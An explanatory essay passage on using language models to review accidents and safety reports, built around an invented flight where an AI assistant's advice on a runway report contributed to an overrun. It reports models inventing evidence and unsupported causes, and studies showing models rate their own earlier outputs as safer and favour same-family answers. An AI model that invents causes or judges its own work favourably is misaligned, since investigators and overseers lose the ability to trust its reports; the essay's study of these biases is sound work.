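6. The assistant's recommendation probably contributed to the overrun. *Moderate confidence. The simulator trial points this way, but its margin of error is wide. The captain had favoured another airport until he saw the recommendation.*
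7. The investigation could not establish why the model sometimes gives an older report more influence than a newer one. *Its written reasoning fits the error but does not explain it.*

Based on these findings, the vendor should have ordinary software remove superseded runway reports before the model receives them, which would work even though the seventh finding remains open. It should also repeat its tests of conflicting reports enough times to catch an error that occurs 7% of the time. The airline should show the age of the runway report next to the spare distance, and require crews to recalculate whenever a controller gives them a new report. The air traffic service should remind controllers to correct incomplete replies about braking. Until the vendor makes its repair, crews can keep using the assistant, provided they ask the airport for its latest runway report before they accept a diversion.

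## Using AI to carry out the review

The assistant's fault on the invented flight was discovered only because the aircraft overran the runway. Other crews who received the same bad advice may have mentioned it in voluntary safety reports that nobody had time to study. A language model can read thousands of these reports. Researchers are also testing models on two other parts of a review, the timeline and the debrief.

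### From a report to a category

Safety staff code reports, which means assigning their contents to fixed categories that they can count. A common scheme in aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), has four levels: unsafe acts by operators, preconditions such as fatigue, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences such as staffing policy. Suppose a first officer files this report:

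> The assistant's figures gave us 500 metres to spare. On the approach, the tower passed us a new runway report. I was on the phone to the cabin crew, and we did not redo the figures. We stopped close to the end of the runway. I had been up since four.

The airline's software sends the model this text and the HFACS definitions, with instructions to list every category that applies and quote the words that support each one. The model might return the first two columns below.

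| Words quoted | Category | Does the report support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "we did not redo the figures" | Unsafe act: missed step | Yes |
| "on the phone to the cabin crew" | Precondition: distraction | Partly. The call happened, but the pilot doesn't blame it |
| "up since four" | Precondition: fatigue | No. The pilot gives a waking time, but neither the time of the flight nor any sign of tiredness |
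| "gave us 500 metres to spare" | Precondition: overreliance on the assistant | No. The pilot doesn't explain why the crew kept the old figure |
| None | Supervision: poor training | No. The pilot doesn't mention training |

Ordinary software can reject the last row because it has no quotation, and check that the other quotations appear in the report. It can't detect that two of those quotations don't support their categories. A human coder might make the same guesses, but could phone the first officer to check them.

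Inferred causes matter more when they are counted across many reports. Suppose 200 of an airline's 10,000 reports describe a training gap, and the model finds them all but also wrongly infers a training gap in 5% of the other 9,800. That adds 490 false cases, so 71% of the training gaps in the airline's statistics are false. The airline might then pay for unnecessary training.

### How well models agree with experts

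Models do best when they only have to decide what a report is about. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, a model sorted reports by whether they concerned medication and agreed with the experts on 192 of 200 (96%). Most of the errors came from ambiguous wording. For example, the model mistook the name of a sales catalogue for a drug. In two cases, it applied its instructions so strictly that it overlooked communication problems the pharmacists thought relevant.

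Even 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts agree. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a sound way to measure this. Two people classify each incident separately and then settle their differences, which shows how often they initially agreed and how often each model matches their consensus.

Finding causes is harder. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four models the narratives of 19 radiotherapy incidents and asked for the root causes. Two of five medical physicists graded the answers for each case, without knowing which model had written them. They found unsupported or inaccurate content in 11% of the analyses by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61% of those by OpenAI's o3, with GPT-4o and Grok 3 in between. Most of this content was minor explanatory detail that didn't change the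 recommended actions. All four are older models, so current ones may do better.

About 70% of the causes that Gemini 2.5 Pro listed matched the experts' published analysis, yet the physicists accepted 92% as correct. Published analyses leave things out, so some of the extra causes were probably real. But a physicist who reads the same short narrative as the model can confirm only that a cause is plausible, and would need the hospital's records to know whether it was present.

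No expert checked the results of the largest aviation study. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Matthews, 2025) ran a small open model on 254,126 reports that pilots, controllers and others had sent to NASA's voluntary scheme between 1988 and 2024. The model had to quote examples of people preventing or containing trouble. It found 146,517 examples of responding to a problem, 101,816 of learning from one, 48,359 of monitoring, and only 244 of anticipating.

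Pilots plan for weather and fuel on nearly every flight. They may not write it down, but the model found fewer than one example per thousand reports, which looks more like a fault in the model or its instructions. The summaries it wrote afterwards contain clearer mistakes, such as listing "Failure to Follow ATC Instructions" among the good responses in runway incidents.

### Timelines from recordings and logs

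To build a timeline, an investigator has to transcribe speech, identify the speakers and put several records on one clock. On the invented flight, the assistant's log shows its answer at 15:54, and the captain chose airport C at 15:57. If the log's clock was four minutes slow, the answer arrived at 15:58, after the decision, and can't have influenced it. Software that merged the log with the record of the captain's decision without checking the clocks would wrongly show the answer coming first. Investigators can align the clocks using an event that both records contain, such as a chime when the answer appears.

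Most research on AI-built timelines comes from computing, where logs are plentiful and researchers can know the right answer. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) has models reconstruct an intruder's path from security logs and compares the result with the known timeline of the attack. *SLS-Bench* (2026) starts from 289 public reports of software failures, models selected incidents, and uses each model to generate artificial logs and a reference summary. An aviation authority could do something similar with simulator sessions, because the instructors know exactly which problems they introduced and when.

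Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tested how well models identify a cause from such records. They had six open models make 48,000 diagnoses of single faults in two cloud computing systems. The best model named both the faulty component and the type of fault among its three guesses in 36% of cases on the smaller system and 9% on the larger one. The most common flaws in the models' reasoning included inventing evidence and putting events in the wrong order. Removing the records of calls between programs often improved the diagnosis, apparently because there were so many that they obscured rarer signals. An investigator who gives an AI every available recording may therefore get a worse answer than one who gives it a selection.

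These were open models that a company could run on its own computers, and they were well behind today's best. Accident investigators still have reason to be careful. The NTSB's *M-25-21 Compliance Plan* lists technical accuracy, the security of sensitive investigation data and a shortage of AI specialists among the barriers to using AI in the agency's own work.

### Debriefs after training and real calls

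In a debrief, a team reviews a session, usually with an instructor, to work out what it did and why. *Integrating Virtual Reality and Large Language Models for Team-Based Non-Technical Skills Training (2026)* describes VORTeX, a system in which a surgical team handles an emergency in a virtual operating room. A language model then sorts what people said into categories such as leadership and decision-making, and the software draws a graph of who spoke to whom.

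Such a graph can show an instructor that a nurse never addressed the surgeon, which is easy to miss while running a scenario. It is worse at showing whether anybody listened. For example, a graph of the Tupolev cockpit over Überlingen would count both the copilot's warning and the instructor's mistaken reply as communication.

*LogiDebrief* (2025) reviews real calls to 911, the American emergency number, by combining a language model with formal rules about what must happen and when. A hypothetical rule might require CPR instructions to start within a minute of the caller saying that the patient isn't breathing. The model identifies what the caller and call-taker said, and the software checks this against the rules, so a call-taker who disagrees with the result can see which rule the call broke. But the check depends on the model's reading of the call. If the model records a caller's guess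 that the patient is breathing as fact, the CPR rule may never apply, and the software would then pass a call in which the call-taker missed a cardiac arrest.

Other researchers are testing AI in debriefings. In Zurich, Tscholl, Ebensperger and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in simulation debriefings*, gathered the views of simulation experts and learners. Pico, Bouhadiba and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models for Structured Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis*, used the models to analyse debriefings, with a standard scale for debriefing quality. Opinions and quality scores cannot establish whether a team handles its next emergency better. That would take a trial comparing teams after debriefings with and without AI.

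When a good instructor is available, the AI should probably only assist, because a team learns partly by having to explain itself to someone who can ask awkward questions. But many ambulance crews get no debrief, and for them a mediocre AI debrief may be better than nothing.

### What reading everything adds

The best argument for AI review is that staff can't read everything. Suppose 40 of an airline group's 10,000 reports mention that an assistant used an old runway report, and staff read a random 500. On average they will find two of the 40, with a 13% chance of finding none. Even if they find two, those reports may go to different people at different bases, who each take theirs for a one-off.

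If a model flags 80% of the relevant reports and wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff have about 130 reports to read, and 32 of them describe the fault. The model's mistakes add some reading time and miss a few cases, but they don't enter the statistics, because a person decides what each flagged report means. Finding reports is therefore a much safer use of a model than counting causes. But somebody has to think to ask about old runway reports, and searching for patterns that nobody has named yet brings back the problem of inferred causes.

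AI can also check codes that interested parties have assigned. American manufacturers code the incident reports about their own medical devices, and earlier research found that these codes are often wrong. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* describes a model that recoded all the reports from their text without seeing the manufacturers' codes. A regulator could do the same with reports from vendors of AI assistants, who have a reason to code an incident as "user error" rather than "software fault".

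### The first plausible story

People tend to settle on the first explanation that fits, and so do language models. In the cloud computing study, a model that settled early on one explanation was at least 45% less likely to be right than one that didn't. This is only a correlation, and hard cases may lead to both early settling and wrong answers. But a fluent wrong explanation is especially dangerous in an accident review, because the people who read it first may also stop looking for other explanations.

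One of the radiotherapy incidents was a routine alert in which nothing had gone wrong, but three of the four models still gave causes for it. The fourth gave none. The physicists considered this correct, yet the model failed every measure the researchers had set in advance. Tuning models on such scores would train them to invent causes.

Riddell and colleagues suggest making models consider several explanations early and adding automatic checks on the evidence and the order of events. They didn't test these remedies, and the first could encourage weak explanations. Their task always required three, and when the evidence supported only one or two, models seemed to add another anyway. Reviewers could ask for alternatives while accepting "the records don't establish a cause" as a full answer. Wang and colleagues sensibly insist that experts verify every cause, but the experts should write down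 their own view before they read the model's answer, or they may simply adopt it.

### Candour when software hears everything

Just culture is meant to keep people willing to speak openly, and automatic analysis could undermine it. In May 2026 the NTSB took its public investigation files offline after people used AI to recreate cockpit sound from the crash of UPS flight 2976, which had killed 15 people in Kentucky. American law forbids the agency to release cockpit audio. The agency had published only spectrograms, pictures of the frequencies in a sound, while trying to identify a ringing noise. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reports that a man who knew nothing about audio turned the pictures back into sound in about ten minutes.

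Congress passed the law after the release of a 1988 recording embarrassed a Delta crew, who had joked about flight attendants' dating habits just before they crashed. Any promise to protect recordings now has to cover anything people can derive from them, including images, transcripts and AI scores.

A more everyday worry is how employers will use these tools. Suppose a call-taker handles 2,000 calls a year and makes a small slip in 1% of them. A supervisor who listens to 2% of the calls will catch, on average, one slip every two and a half years. Software that checks every call can find all 20 each year. The call-taker's work is no worse, but their file now lists many more errors, and they may start to follow the script even when the caller needs something else.

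Running the model on the organisation's own computers helps prevent leaks. Matthews chose a model that can run this way because airlines don't let confidential pilot reports leave the company. But running it in-house doesn't protect staff from their employer, who owns the computers. For that, staff would need a rule that extends just culture to debrief data, and a chance to correct the AI's account before a manager sees it.

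Nobody seems to have measured whether automatic analysis makes people less candid, or whether such rules prevent it. An employer could track how often staff report things that no recording would reveal, such as advice they considered and rejected. If staff mostly stop making those reports once the software is in use, the employer has lost information that the software can't replace.

### An AI that judges its own advice

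An airline might use one model both to advise crews and to review what happened. The model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, as the replay showed, and its verdict on its own advice may also be biased in that advice's favour. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the same actions in different settings. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own output than when a user presented it in a new session. Simply telling a model that it had written something didn't produce this effect, and letting it reason for longer didn't reliably remove it.

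The easiest safeguard is therefore to open a new session and supply the log as an outside document, which gave better judgements in those tests but doesn't remove every bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models choose between pairs of answers in 9,312 trials. No model judged its own text, but each family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the others. The order of the answers had an even larger effect, and swapping them changed the winner in 55% of pairs. The models were older and were judging the quality of text, so the figures may not apply to accident logs.

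An investigator can use an AI reviewer from a different developer than the assistant's and show it competing explanations in both orders. Riddell and colleagues took the first precaution by choosing GPT-5 to grade the other models' reasoning. Results on the cockpit benchmark suggest that a different developer's model may still share the assistant's blind spots. Before relying on any AI reviewer, an airline could mix in logs with known assistant errors and count how many the reviewer catches.
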